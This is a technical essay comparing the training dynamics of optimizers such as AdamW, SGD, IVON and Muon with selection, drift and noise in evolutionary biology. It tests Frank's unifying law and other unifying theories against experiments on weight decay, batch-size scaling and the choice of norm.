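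Adam without noise behaves much like sign descent. Its steps average at most about η in size, while the decay has size ηλ|θ|, so the decay is always larger than the average step when |θ| exceeds 1/λ. Below 1/λ, a parameter near its best value keeps stepping back and forth across it, and slightly more or longer steps in one direction are enough to cancel the decay. The parameter can therefore settle at its best value as though there were no decay.

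This contradicts Frank's account, in which parameters that improve performance only weakly end up close to zero. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent left such a parameter (h = 0.01) at 0.09. AdamW's limit at the same λ is 10, so if the run converges, the weak parameter reaches 1, just as a strong one does. With λ = 2, the limit is 0.5, and the weak and strong parameters both stop there. In Frank's form, the bias is the same, γ = −ηλθ, in all of these cases.

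Gradient noise partly restores Frank's account. If the noise has a standard deviation σ much larger than the slope, Adam's average step is roughly η times the slope divided by σ. Setting this equal to the decay gives θ = h/(h + λσ). This is a rough calculation, not a result from Xie and Li. With σ = 1, the weak parameter is again at 0.09. Xie and Li likewise expect parameters to rarely reach the limit when the noise is large.

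The limit was tested on a small two-layer transformer trained to predict Penn Treebank text, using the full dataset at every step. With weight decay λ = 1 and λ = 2, the largest parameter should end up no larger than 1 and 0.5, respectively. It stayed within these bounds both when β₁ and β₂ were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95. Without decay, the largest parameter kept growing.

The limit did not hold at Adam's default values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Xie and Li's bound for runs of finite length explains why. It requires ηλ to be well below 1 − β₂, which is 0.001 at these defaults, but ηλ was about 0.003 or more in this test. The more common choice of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 would meet that condition, but the limit would then be 10, which is so large that it would rarely affect an ordinary parameter.

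If decay were meant to hold parameters near zero, weakening it late in training should do harm. Apte tried this with Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. He multiplied the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so the decay shrank faster than the steps. In theory, the final pull toward zero then disappears, and gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss reaches the true minimum.

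On a language model with 932 million parameters, the modified version reached the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used the same settings, so retuning the standard run's decay might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit of decay comes from its effect during training rather than from the final parameter values it produces.

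### Decay as a second learning rate

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Shrinking all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't make the network simpler. But it does make the network learn faster, because only the direction of the weight vector affects the output, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one.

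Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated how far decay would shorten the weights. They assumed that noise dominates the gradients, so that AdamW's steps point in random directions. A random step is nearly at right angles to a long vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem it adds its own squared length to the vector's. Allowing for momentum, each gradient adds about η²n to the squared length of a vector with n weights. Decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. The two balance when

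|θ|² = ηn/(2λ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight has a size of about 0.07. The weight vector turns by about √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step, or 0.19 degrees when β₁ = 0.9. Neither estimate depends on the size of the gradients.

These predictions use only the settings. Kosson and colleagues checked the predicted angle on ResNet-50, an image network, using the matching formula for SGD with momentum, and on a version of the language model GPT-2 trained with AdamW. Every layer whose weights could be rescaled without changing the output converged to the predicted rate of turning. The final layer of ResNet-50, whose weights can't be rescaled this way, turned more slowly.

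They then removed weight decay, held each weight vector at a fixed length and turned it at the predicted rate. If decay works mainly by controlling the rate of turning, this should preserve its benefits. For GPT-2 on web text, the final loss was 3.18 with ordinary AdamW, 3.21 without decay and 3.18 with controlled turning.

A translation model at first did far worse than the original. Its original weight decay was too weak for it to reach the balance during training, so the calculated rate of turning was much too low. After retuning, the model matched the original.

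The same theory may explain why AdamW works better than a penalty. With a penalty, how fast a layer turns depends on the size of its gradients, which differs between layers. In an image network trained with a penalty, some layers turned about 30 times faster than others, while under AdamW they all turned at similar rates. Making the layers turn at equal rates roughly closed the gap in accuracy, which is better evidence for this explanation than the correlation alone.

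The random-walk assumption is less reliable early in training. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) measured what made the weights grow in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The learning signal, not noise, accounted for 88–94% of the early growth. Later in the run, the learning rate fell, which lowered the balance point, and the weights lagged behind it. The balance formula is therefore more reliable for a long run at a steady learning rate than for the first few thousand steps.

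Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, applied the theory to the problem of tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a larger one. μP, a popular set of rules for this, divides the learning rate by the factor by which the network gets wider. At the balance, the relative size of each step is proportional to √(ηλ), so if a network becomes 16 times wider and λ stays the same, its relative steps eventually become four times smaller. Raising λ sixteenfold keeps them the same.

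In experiments on LLaMA-type language models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate carried over well across widths only if λ rose in this way. The assumptions behind μP's smaller steps held only briefly at the start of these runs. For most of training, weight decay kept the relative changes in a layer's output similar across widths.

In Frank's formula, Mf and γ add within a step. Over many steps they interact, because γ controls the length of the weights and therefore how much a given Mf changes the network. This means γ sets the speed of learning, even though it contains no information about performance.

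### Decay as a fading memory

The parameters that decay shrinks are themselves the product of past steps. If uₜ is Adam's rescaled gradient average, so that Adam's step is −ηuₜ, then AdamW's update is

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ + ηλ × (−uₜ/λ)

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that AdamW's parameters are a running average of past updates, each multiplied by −1/λ. This average has the same form as momentum and covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, after which about 37% of an update's original effect remains.

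γ therefore also depends on past forces. Within one step, γ is independent of performance, as Frank defines it. Over many steps, decay gradually cancels the effects of earlier forces and of the parameters' starting values at the same rate.

Wang and Aitchison guessed that the best length of this memory, measured in passes through the training data, would stay about the same as the dataset grew. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, four times as much data means four times as many steps per pass, so the best λ should fall to a quarter. They trained two kinds of image network on subsets of ImageNet, and a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, half and all of a web-text collection. In each case the best λ fell as the data grew, while the best memory length changed much less. They also predicted that wider networks trained under μP would need a larger λ, and confirmed it before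 the later LLaMA tests.

Large language models usually see their data only once, and here the guess needed correcting. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured the memory as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size and D the amount of training data. For a given model and dataset, the best τ stayed the same over a wide range of batch sizes, so doubling the batch means doubling λ. This agreed with Wang and Aitchison's view. But the best τ fell as the amount of data per parameter rose, approximately in proportion to one over its square root. For a fixed model, batch size and learning rate, four times as much data should therefore halve λ, not quarter it.

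The fit was close (R² = 0.975) and also held for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of it. One of these was a model with 3.3 billion parameters, which took about a thousand times as much computation to train as a small model in the fit. Although the rule predicts the best setting well, the gain from using it is small. For a model with 610 million parameters, tuning λ instead of keeping it at 0.1 lowered the loss by 0.032 at the largest batch size and by 0.016 or less at most of the others.

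Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging view is formally flawed because it treats the updates as given, although each one depends on the parameters that earlier updates produced. Frank's law takes f as given in the same way. Both are exact regroupings of an update that engineers already had, so neither could be false. Wang and Aitchison got a prediction from the averaging view by adding a claim about which quantity would stay constant as the data grew. Experiments could then show where that claim held and where it needed changing. Frank's entry for weight decay, γ = −ηλθ, includes no such claim about λ. The scaling rules came from studying AdamW's update directly.

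## Whether noise acts alike in selection and in training

Frank leaves the noise term, ξ = √D ε, out of his treatment of momentum, Adam and weight decay by assuming very large batches. He treats noise separately, using two algorithms that have no bias.

**Stochastic Langevin search** adds random noise to each step on purpose:

Δθ = ηM∇U + √(2ηM) ε

The covariance of this noise is D = 2ηM, so the matrix M scales both the force and the noise. Frank typically takes M to be inverse curvature, which makes the noise largest in directions where the performance surface has little curvature.

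The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from sampling. Frank writes the update as η(∇U + ξ), where ξ is the error in the minibatch gradient. The training data determine the shape of this noise.

When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the path samples many locations around the route a noiseless optimizer would have taken. Frank says this sampling turns a single-vector method into something like a population method. Noise might therefore help to fill the main gap in his argument, which is that a network in ordinary training has no population.

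### Drift and minibatches

In biology, the standard source of noise is genetic drift, the random change that occurs because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. If Nₑ parents are drawn at random from a population with genetic covariance matrix G, their mean has covariance G/Nₑ.

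If G is the earlier matrix, with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and Nₑ is 100, the changes drift makes to the two trait means each generation have variances of 0.02 and 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01. The traits tend to drift in the same direction because their genetic covariance is positive, which is also why selection on one shifts the other.

Selection and drift together therefore have the same form as Langevin search. If G stayed constant, the long-run chance that the population's mean is at a given point would be proportional to mean fitness raised to the power 2Nₑ. This is Frank's weighting e^(kU), where U is the log of mean fitness and k = 2Nₑ. A peak with a mean fitness of 1.01 would be about 7.3 times as likely as an equally broad peak at 1.00 if Nₑ were 100, but only 1.2 times as likely if Nₑ were 10.

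Biologists use the drift formula to test for selection. Populations that have only drifted should differ with covariance G(t/Nₑ) after t generations apart. *Intense natural selection preceded the invasion of new adaptive zones*, a study of leaf-nosed bats, explains that t and Nₑ are constants in any one comparison, so the pattern of differences between species should match the pattern of variation within them. *Skull variation in Afro-Eurasian monkeys* applies the same test and attributes the variation to both adaptive and non-adaptive processes. Both papers use the covariance of the measured traits in place of G, a common shortcut that some biologists have criticized.

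*Eco-evolutionary dynamics for finite populations and the noise-induced reversal of selection* (Bhat and Guttal, 2024) starts from individual births and deaths and shows that the noise in a trait's mean depends on turnover, the sum of a variant's birth and death rates, as well as on the trait variance. The drift formula, in which the noise is proportional to the trait variance, therefore holds only when turnover is unrelated to a variant's squared distance from the mean. Suppose three equally common variants have the values 1, 2 and 3. If all have a turnover of 2, the noise in the mean is proportional to 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. If the two extreme variants have a turnover of 2.5 and the middle one has 1, the average turnover is still 2, but the noise is proportional to 1.67.

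In SGD, the noise comes from differences among the training examples' gradients. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives its covariance, κ, for examples drawn with replacement. To calculate κ, one subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient, multiplies every pair of entries in the difference, averages these products over the training set and divides by the batch size B. For an optimizer with a fixed metric M, the noise in the steps has covariance MκM.

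The batch size acts like Nₑ, since both divide the covariance of the noise. But doubling G doubles the variance of drift, whereas doubling M quadruples the variance of the noise in a training step. κ can also have a completely different pattern from M.

Minibatch noise is more like fluctuating selection than like drift. A minibatch changes the slope, as a year's weather can change the fitness slopes, whereas drift changes which members reproduce. If the fitness slopes vary from year to year with covariance κ, the population's response varies with covariance GκG.

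### Does a noisy path behave like a population?

Two older papers support part of Frank's claim. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) treats SGD with a constant learning rate as a random process that settles into a stationary distribution centered on the optimum. The learning rate, batch size and preconditioner determine the distribution's shape. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with suitable settings, this distribution approximates a Bayesian posterior, so running SGD yields approximate posterior samples. With other settings, the distribution can be far from the posterior.

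A short calculation gives the best case for Frank. Suppose the gradients of single examples have a covariance equal to the curvature matrix H, as they do near the optimum of a model that describes the data correctly. Then κ = H/B. For small steps with a fixed metric, the covariance of the optimizer's positions settles at

M/(2B)

The noisy path then has a covariance proportional to its metric, as a population does. The noiseless oscillations in the central flow lacked this property.

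In a population, the spread of the members determines how far selection can move the mean. In training the causation is reversed, because M determines the spread. If an engineer halves the batch size and leaves M unchanged, the spread doubles but the response to a given force stays the same.

The result also requires the path to have settled. Under plain SGD, this takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps in a direction of curvature h, or a million steps when η = 0.01 and h = 0.0001. Large networks may have no single optimum to settle around, and may instead keep drifting along a valley floor, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem on momentum.

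Noise might also help a network leave a bad solution. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the efficiency of this escape by how well the noise covariance aligns with the curvature of the loss. They derived two conditions under which uneven noise is more efficient than uniform noise, which has equal size in every direction, and argued that SGD's noise meets both. In experiments, they compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent plus uniform noise.

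The alignment of noise with curvature matters because, near a minimum of the loss with Hessian H, noise with covariance D raises the expected loss by about half the trace of HD. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, one with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 1. Noise distributed in proportion to curvature then raises the loss about 25 times as much as the same total amount spread evenly, so it pushes the network out of steep valleys much harder.

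This is nearly the opposite of Frank's Langevin search, which puts the most noise where curvature is lowest. Frank argues that noise helps most there because it can carry the search across a flat or slightly unfavorable region. Both kinds of exploration may be useful. Drift is more like Langevin search, because the earlier balance between mutation and selection left less genetic variance in steep directions.

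Later work complicates the account of escape from sharp minima. Work on the edge of stability showed that full-batch gradient descent leaves regions that are too sharp for its learning rate even without noise. Researchers also disagree about whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with rare but very large jumps that could carry a network out of a valley in one step. Malladi and colleagues note that one measurement used as evidence for heavy tails can misclassify Gaussian noise as heavy-tailed when there are many parameters, and they consider the question open.

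### Adam and the square-root rule

In Adam, noise also affects the metric M, because the average of squared gradients includes the noise variance, σ². When σ is much larger than a parameter's true gradient g, M is about η/σ. If we ignore momentum, the random part of each step then has a standard deviation of about η for every such parameter.

Removing the noise ξ therefore also changes other parts of Frank's formula. With g = 0.01 and σ = 1, for example, M would eventually become a hundred times larger.

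The same fact helps engineers predict how to change the learning rate when they increase the batch size, as they often do when they move to more hardware. Malladi and colleagues start with a constant gradient. Over k steps, the parameter moves by kηg/σ on average, with a variance of kη². To keep the mean and variance the same when the batch size changes, η must be proportional to 1/σ, and therefore to √B, and k must be proportional to 1/B.

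For example, suppose the mean gradient g is 0.01, the standard deviation σ of the gradient noise is 1, and the learning rate η is 0.001. After 10,000 steps, the average movement and its standard deviation are both 0.1. A batch four times as large reduces σ to 0.5. With that batch and 2,500 steps, doubling η gives 0.05 for both, and quadrupling η gives 0.1 for both.

For plain SGD, the average movement is kηg and the variance is kη²σ², so the learning rate should instead rise in proportion to B. According to Malladi and colleagues, researchers believed for a few years that theory supported a square-root rule for SGD too. That rule can be derived by holding the noise of a single step constant and ignoring that larger batches mean fewer steps.

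The full rule for Adam also changes the other settings. When the batch grows by a factor of four, the rule multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by four and halves ε. The defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 become 0.6 and 0.996. At a factor of ten, β₁ reaches zero, so a larger increase requires a starting β₁ above 0.9.

Malladi and colleagues prove that runs related by this rule approximately follow the same stochastic differential equation, which describes smooth change with random noise. The error in this approximation shrinks as the learning rate falls. The proof requires a smooth loss and noise that has no extreme tails and dominates the gradient. They also show, for a simple case, that no such approximation exists when the gradient dominates the noise.

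In tests of the rule on two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, performance differed by at most 3% between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. In larger tests, small-batch and large-batch runs differed by at most 1.5% in accuracy on images and by at most 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text.

These tests show that the rule roughly preserves performance, but not that it finds the best learning rate. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) makes this point and cites later experiments on language models in which the best learning rate for AdamW and Muon did grow roughly as the square root of the batch size. It also cites work showing that for Adam-style updates, the best rate can rise and then fall as batches grow. In its own analysis of a noisy bowl-shaped loss, directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can favor different rules, which may be one reason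 a single rule can fail.

An evolving population has no equivalent of this adjustment. Over k generations, selection moves the mean by kGβ and drift adds a variance of kG/Nₑ. The ratio of the two is βNₑ, which does not depend on G, so only weaker selection can offset a larger population. In SGD and Adam the corresponding ratio depends on η, so an engineer can compensate for a larger batch by changing η alone.

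### How noise can push in one direction

Frank defines ξ to have a mean of zero, so it cannot shift the average parameter by itself. But noise can still have a directional effect if it passes through a curved function.

*A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) gives a small biological example. One type of animal has the trait value 0 and leaves either 0 or 1 descendants with equal probability. The other has the value 1 and leaves 1 or 2, also with equal probability. In an infinite population with equal numbers of each type, the second type leaves three times as many descendants, so the mean trait value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a change of 6/24. With only one animal of each type, the average change over the four possible outcomes is 7/24.

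Chance can strengthen selection because a type's share of the next generation depends on the total number of descendants. When that total happens to be small, each descendant makes up a larger share of it. Rice notes that the ordinary Price equation, which is exact only in hindsight, cannot predict this effect.

His version treats fitness as random and shows that populations also tend to evolve toward traits with less variable fitness and traits with positively skewed fitness, where a few individuals do exceptionally well. Both tendencies weaken as the population grows if each animal's luck is independent, but they persist even in very large populations if all animals with the same trait share the same luck, as in a drought.

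Rice also finds a term with no counterpart in Price's equation. It applies when an individual's number of offspring is linked to what those offspring are like, for example if a parent that happens to have many young raises smaller ones.

Bhat and Guttal find that populations whose total size fluctuates tend to shift toward types with low turnover, meaning fewer births and deaths. Suppose there are ten animals of each of two types. If the first type gains one, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.524. If it loses one, its share falls to 0.474. Equal chances of gaining and losing an animal therefore lower its share on average, and a type with more births and deaths undergoes such changes more often. If the total were fixed at 20, the rise and fall in share would be equal, so the average share would stay the same.

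This turnover effect can outweigh natural selection. Suppose the first type's birth rate is higher by 0.21 and its death rate by 0.20. Selection favors it by 0.01, but in a population of 20 the turnover effect is −0.41/20, or about −0.02, so its share is expected to fall. In a population of 1,000, the turnover effect is only about −0.0004, so its share is expected to rise. Williams calls this effect "noise-induced biasing" in *How Randomness Can Flip Evolution*, a summary for the American Society of Naturalists.

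A slower effect appears when the amount of noise depends on the population's composition. Populations then tend to spend more time in states where the noise is low.

The same thing can happen in training. A parameter on a flat stretch of the loss may take random steps that are twice as large on the left half as on the right. It then leaves the left half more readily, and in the long run it spends about four times as long on the right, even though no gradient pushes it there.

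The curvature of the loss can also turn noise into a push on the network. Random movement from minibatches pushes the network toward flatter regions, as the regular oscillations of full-batch training do.

A third way noise can cause drift depends on the optimizer. Suppose a gradient is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero. SGD then does not move on average. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, which is usually positive, so it moves by −0.8η per step on average. Adam at its default settings largely avoids this drift, because each gradient has little influence on its own scaling.

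In Frank's law, all of these pushes must be included in Mf or b because ξ averages zero, but the law doesn't give their size. Bhat and Guttal's stochastic version of the Price equation gives one of them as a separate term, the negative of the covariance between turnover and the trait, divided by population size. A biologist who had measured birth and death rates beforehand could use this term to make a forecast.

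### Vanchurin's exponents

If selection and training both have a metric and a noise covariance, the relation between the two might reveal which optimizer evolution resembles. Vanchurin (2025), in *Geometric Learning Dynamics*, proposes that they are related by a power law:

g ∝ κ^α

Here g is the inverse of Frank's M, and κ is again the covariance of the gradient noise. For two parameters whose gradient noise has variances of 100 and 1, the law implies the following ratios (the calculation is not Vanchurin's):

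| α | Vanchurin's examples | Ratio of entries in M | Ratio of noise variances in a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SGD, classical evolution | 1 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| ½ | AdaBelief, a variant of Adam | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |
| 1 | Natural gradient, quantum dynamics | 1 : 100 | 1 : 100 |

The exponents assigned to the optimizers are reasonably well supported. SGD's metric does not depend on the noise, so its exponent is zero. AdaBelief divides by the typical deviation of a gradient from its running average, which is close to the square root of the noise variance. Adam matches its assigned exponent when noise dominates, but on a steep slope with little noise its metric depends mainly on the gradient. AdaBelief and Adam both use only the diagonal of κ. The natural gradient has an exponent of one only if the Fisher information matrix matches the noise covariance, which is not generally true when the model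 fits the data poorly.

The exponent of zero for evolution has less support. Vanchurin models evolution much like the training by mutation that Whitelam and colleagues studied, so the average change is proportional to the covariance of the random jumps times the fitness slope. He assumes that this covariance is the same everywhere, so a change of coordinates can turn it into the identity matrix, which is SGD's metric.

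But a change of coordinates would do the same for any constant metric, including one an engineer chose for its curvature. It also changes κ. In fact, every value of α except 1 depends on the units of measurement. Suppose two traits fit α = ½, with noise variances of 100 and 1 and entries of 10 and 1 in g. Measuring the second trait in millimeters instead of centimeters divides its entries in both matrices by 100. The ratios become 10,000 for the noise and 1,000 for g, which gives α = ¾. An animal's traits have no natural scale, though a network's parameters at least have the units in which the program stores them.

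Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, leaves evolution's exponent open. He identifies G with the inverse of g by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy for a given average squared distance from the mean. He notes that biologists have measured genetic covariances extensively, but nobody has directly measured the noise covariance. Doing so would require following populations over many generations and separating selection from chance.

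Existing theory suggests that the answer depends on the source of the noise. If the random changes come from drift, their covariance is G/Nₑ, and Vanchurin's formulas give α = 1, not zero. If they come from optima that jump at random, with the same variance for every trait, the noise in each fitness slope is proportional to the square of the curvature. Under the earlier balance between mutation and selection, G is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, and combining the two relations gives α = ¼. These calculations are rough, but they give little reason to expect a single exponent for all of evolution.

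Vanchurin also suggests that the move to α = ½ in some variables may explain the emergence of biological complexity, perhaps even the origin of life. He calls this a tempting interpretation and has not done the analysis needed to establish a phase transition. The idea requires organisms to store and retrieve information about past fluctuations, such as past mutations, and he says that finding a mechanism for this would strongly support the theory. Adam has such a mechanism in its average of squared gradients, but it was designed by people.

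## What other unifying theories of optimizers have produced

Several researchers, including Frank, have fitted many optimizers into one formula. The earlier unifications also began by rederiving existing algorithms, so what they led to is a fair standard for judging his law.

### One rule for a distribution of parameters

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, replace the single parameter vector with a probability distribution over parameter vectors. Training then looks for the distribution q that minimizes

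E(L) − entropy(q)

E(L) is the average loss over the distribution, and entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability at the lowest point of the loss.

The rule is to take natural-gradient steps on this quantity. For a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix P⁻¹, each step becomes

P′ = (1 − ρ)P + ρE(H)
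μ′ = μ − ρP′⁻¹E(∇L)

where ρ is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss. (The loss here is a sum over the training examples plus a term for the prior.) The second line has the form of the Lande equation: the metric is ρ times a covariance, and the force is the average downhill slope across the distribution. The first line gives the next metric, for which Frank's law has no equation.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 in a single parameter, P starts at 1 and ρ = ½. P then goes to 2.5, 3.25 and 3.625 and approaches 4, so the variance, 1/P, settles at ¼. Without the entropy term, P would grow by 2 at each step, to 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the variance would shrink toward zero. Selection alone shrinks the variance of a normally distributed trait in the same way if its log fitness is −½L. The entropy term restores variance, somewhat as mutation does in a population.

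Khan and Rue get the familiar optimizers by restricting the distribution and approximating the averages:

| Algorithm | Normal distribution with | Approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | fixed covariance | slope at the mean instead of the average slope |
| Newton's method | free covariance | slope and curvature at the mean, ρ = 1 |
| SGD | fixed covariance | slope at the mean, minibatches |
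| RMSprop and Adam | diagonal covariance | slope at the mean, minibatches, squared gradients instead of curvature, a square root, a slower rate for the scaling |

Of the algorithms Khan and Rue derive from the Bayesian learning rule, Adam needs the most approximations, and its momentum requires a further change to the rule. The running average in Adam's scaling follows from the rule, but the square root has to be added separately. Khan and Rue state that they do not claim these algorithms work well because they derive from the rule.

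The list of approximations is still useful, because it tells a designer what to try removing.

### An optimizer that came from the rule

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed several of Adam's approximations to build IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). At each step, IVON draws a parameter vector θ from a normal distribution with its own variance σ² for each parameter. It computes the minibatch gradient g at that point and estimates each parameter's curvature as

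ĥ = g(θ − μ)/σ²

For example, the loss 2θ² has curvature 4. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, a draw of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.4 and gives an estimate of 4, while a draw of 0.05 gives an estimate of 1. The estimates average 4 over many draws, because their average is the covariance between gradient and position divided by the variance of position. This ratio is a regression slope across a population of draws, and Frank derives his law from the same kind of quantity.

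IVON keeps a running average of these estimates and divides the gradient average by it, without taking a square root. A single estimate can be negative, so IVON adapts a correction from *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* (2020) that keeps the scaling positive.

IVON's metric is proportional to the covariance of the distribution from which it draws. Adam's metric has no such relation to the spread of its past positions. IVON is therefore much closer to Frank's picture than Adam is, although IVON sets the spread to suit the curvature and normally draws only one vector per step.

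Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 language models on about 49 billion tokens (word fragments). The largest, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, using nearly the same amount of computation. A ResNet-50 image network correctly classified 77.5% of new ImageNet pictures with IVON, 76.6% with SGD and 75.2% with AdamW.

The perplexity gap is about 0.03 in loss, roughly the most that Bergsma and colleagues gained by tuning AdamW's weight decay. For the language models, Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work but tuned IVON's on a smaller model, so tuning may explain part of the gap. AdamW overfits badly on small image datasets, so SGD is the better comparison there. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 scored 75.1% with IVON, 74.5% with SGD and 64.1% with AdamW.

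Shen and colleagues also used the variances that IVON learns to estimate the loss on new data without needing any such data. They estimated how the network's prediction for each training example would change if that example were left out, then added up the resulting losses. On ImageNet, this estimate closely followed the real test loss throughout training. When they instead used variances based on AdamW's squared gradients, the estimate fell close to zero, nearer to the training loss than to the test loss, so Adam's scaling was a poor substitute for a covariance in this test.

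IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a type of layer common in image networks, and drawing more than one vector per step requires more computation. It has not replaced AdamW or Muon.

### A source for Adam's square root

*Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) derives the square root that Khan and Rue had to add. It considers one weight at a time, whose best value keeps moving as the other weights train. Each gradient is a noisy measurement of how far the weight is from that value. A Kalman filter combines these measurements, and its variance σ², the remaining uncertainty about the best value, serves as the weight's learning rate.

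Between steps, the target's random movement adds a fixed amount, η², to the variance. Each new gradient then removes about σ⁴g², with g² standing in for the curvature. The two are equal when

σ² = η/√(g²)

which is Adam's scaling. If the movement instead added a fixed percentage r of the current variance, the balance would be σ² = r/g², with no square root. The Bayesian learning rule restores variance by a percentage, and so its scaling has no square root.

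Population genetics has the same balance. In the earlier calculation, mutation added a fixed variance V and selection removed sG², and the two balance when G = √(V/s). Substituting η² for V and g² for s gives Aitchison's formula. This parallel, which is not in Aitchison's paper, explains the form of Adam's metric better than Frank's comparison does, because it shows what adds variance and what removes it.

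Under Aitchison's filtering theory, quadrupling the curvature should halve Adam's M, just as it halves G, wherever g² tracks curvature. In the noiseless training that central flows describe, the same change cuts M to a quarter. However, g² tracks curvature only when minibatch noise dominates the gradient and the model describes the data well, as Kunstner and colleagues pointed out. Aitchison calls finding a better approximation important future work. The filter's variance also represents uncertainty about a single weight, not variation among competing weights.

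The filter also gives a reason for AdamW's form of weight decay. In Aitchison's model, the target drifts back toward zero between measurements. The filter applies this pull before it uses the new gradient, so Adam's scaling doesn't affect it. IVON instead derives the decay from a fixed prior and rescales it together with the gradient, as it would a penalty. The two Bayesian derivations therefore differ on whether the metric rescales weight decay, and deciding between them takes an experiment like Loshchilov and Hutter's.

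To match good practice, Aitchison also replaced the decay strength implied by his model with an adjustable one, and the raw gradient with a running average. His theory therefore explains where the decay acts but not how strong it should be, and it does not explain momentum.

The resulting optimizer, AdaBayes, behaves like Adam for weights with large squared gradients and like SGD for weights with small ones, whose variance stays near its starting value. Aitchison compared it with SGD and several adaptive optimizers on two image networks and two datasets. In every comparison, one of two versions of AdaBayes had the best result among the adaptive methods. He describes AdaBayes's accuracy on new images as competitive with SGD's.

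### Steepest descent and the choice of norm

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, dispense with both curvature and probability. They look for the step that minimizes

gᵀΔθ + (K/2)‖Δθ‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss, K is a constant and ‖Δθ‖ is a norm, a measure of the step's size. Frank's argument for inverse curvature has the same structure, but his cost is always quadratic. Bernstein and Newhouse also allow costs that are not, and this lets them include Adam.

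Suppose we measure the size of a step by the largest change in any one parameter. Once one parameter has moved by a certain amount, moving the others equally far doesn't make the step any larger, so the best step moves them all by the same amount. With downhill slopes of 1 and 0.1, the best step is (1.1, 1.1)/K, while the ordinary Euclidean norm gives (1, 0.1)/K. The first is sign descent, which is what Adam becomes when both of its running averages are switched off. This account doesn't require Adam's metric to be inverse curvature, which Frank had conceded it is not.

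For a layer's weight matrix, Bernstein and Newhouse favor the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The gradient matrix has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the gradient's strength in each of its main directions. The best step under the spectral norm is proportional to −UVᵀ, which has equal strength in all of these directions. Shampoo takes this step when its running statistics cover only the latest gradient.

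The spectral step differs from the sign descent step when, for example, the gradient is a 2×2 matrix with 3 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two. This gradient has a strength of 4 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). All its entries are positive, so sign descent takes a step with equal entries, which has no effect on inputs along (1, −1). The spectral step is the negative of the identity matrix, which affects both directions equally.

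Bernstein and Newhouse justify the spectral norm with a bound. For a single linear layer with squared loss and inputs of standard length, they prove that the loss after a step ΔW is at most

L + ⟨∇L, ΔW⟩ + ½(d_in/d_out)‖ΔW‖²

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ⟨∇L, ΔW⟩ is the first-order change in the loss. Steepest descent under the spectral norm minimizes this bound. A deep network requires a more complicated argument.

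Choosing the norm after seeing the step would bring back the freedom in Frank's law. Shoji and colleagues prove that any improving step equals Mf for some positive definite M, so any such step is steepest descent under a norm built from M⁻¹. To avoid this, Bernstein and Newhouse propose choosing each norm beforehand, based on the layer's role in the network. They argue, for instance, that embedding layers and ordinary linear layers should have different norms even when their matrices have the same shape.

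*Flavors of Margin* (2024) relies on the account to include Shampoo in a study of implicit bias. Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### What Muon's record adds

Muon takes approximately the spectral step, using the momentum average instead of the latest gradient. Bernstein and Newhouse helped develop it later in 2024, so their theory has the closest connection, of the unifying theories discussed here, to an optimizer used for the largest models. The usual practice of training embedding layers with AdamW and the inner matrices with Muon also fits their advice to treat the two differently.

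The comparisons described earlier mostly favor Muon over AdamW when both train on the same amount of data, but less clearly when both train for the same amount of time. The norm argument is about the quality of each step, so the equal-data results are the ones relevant to the theory, though an engineer paying for a training run has to consider both.

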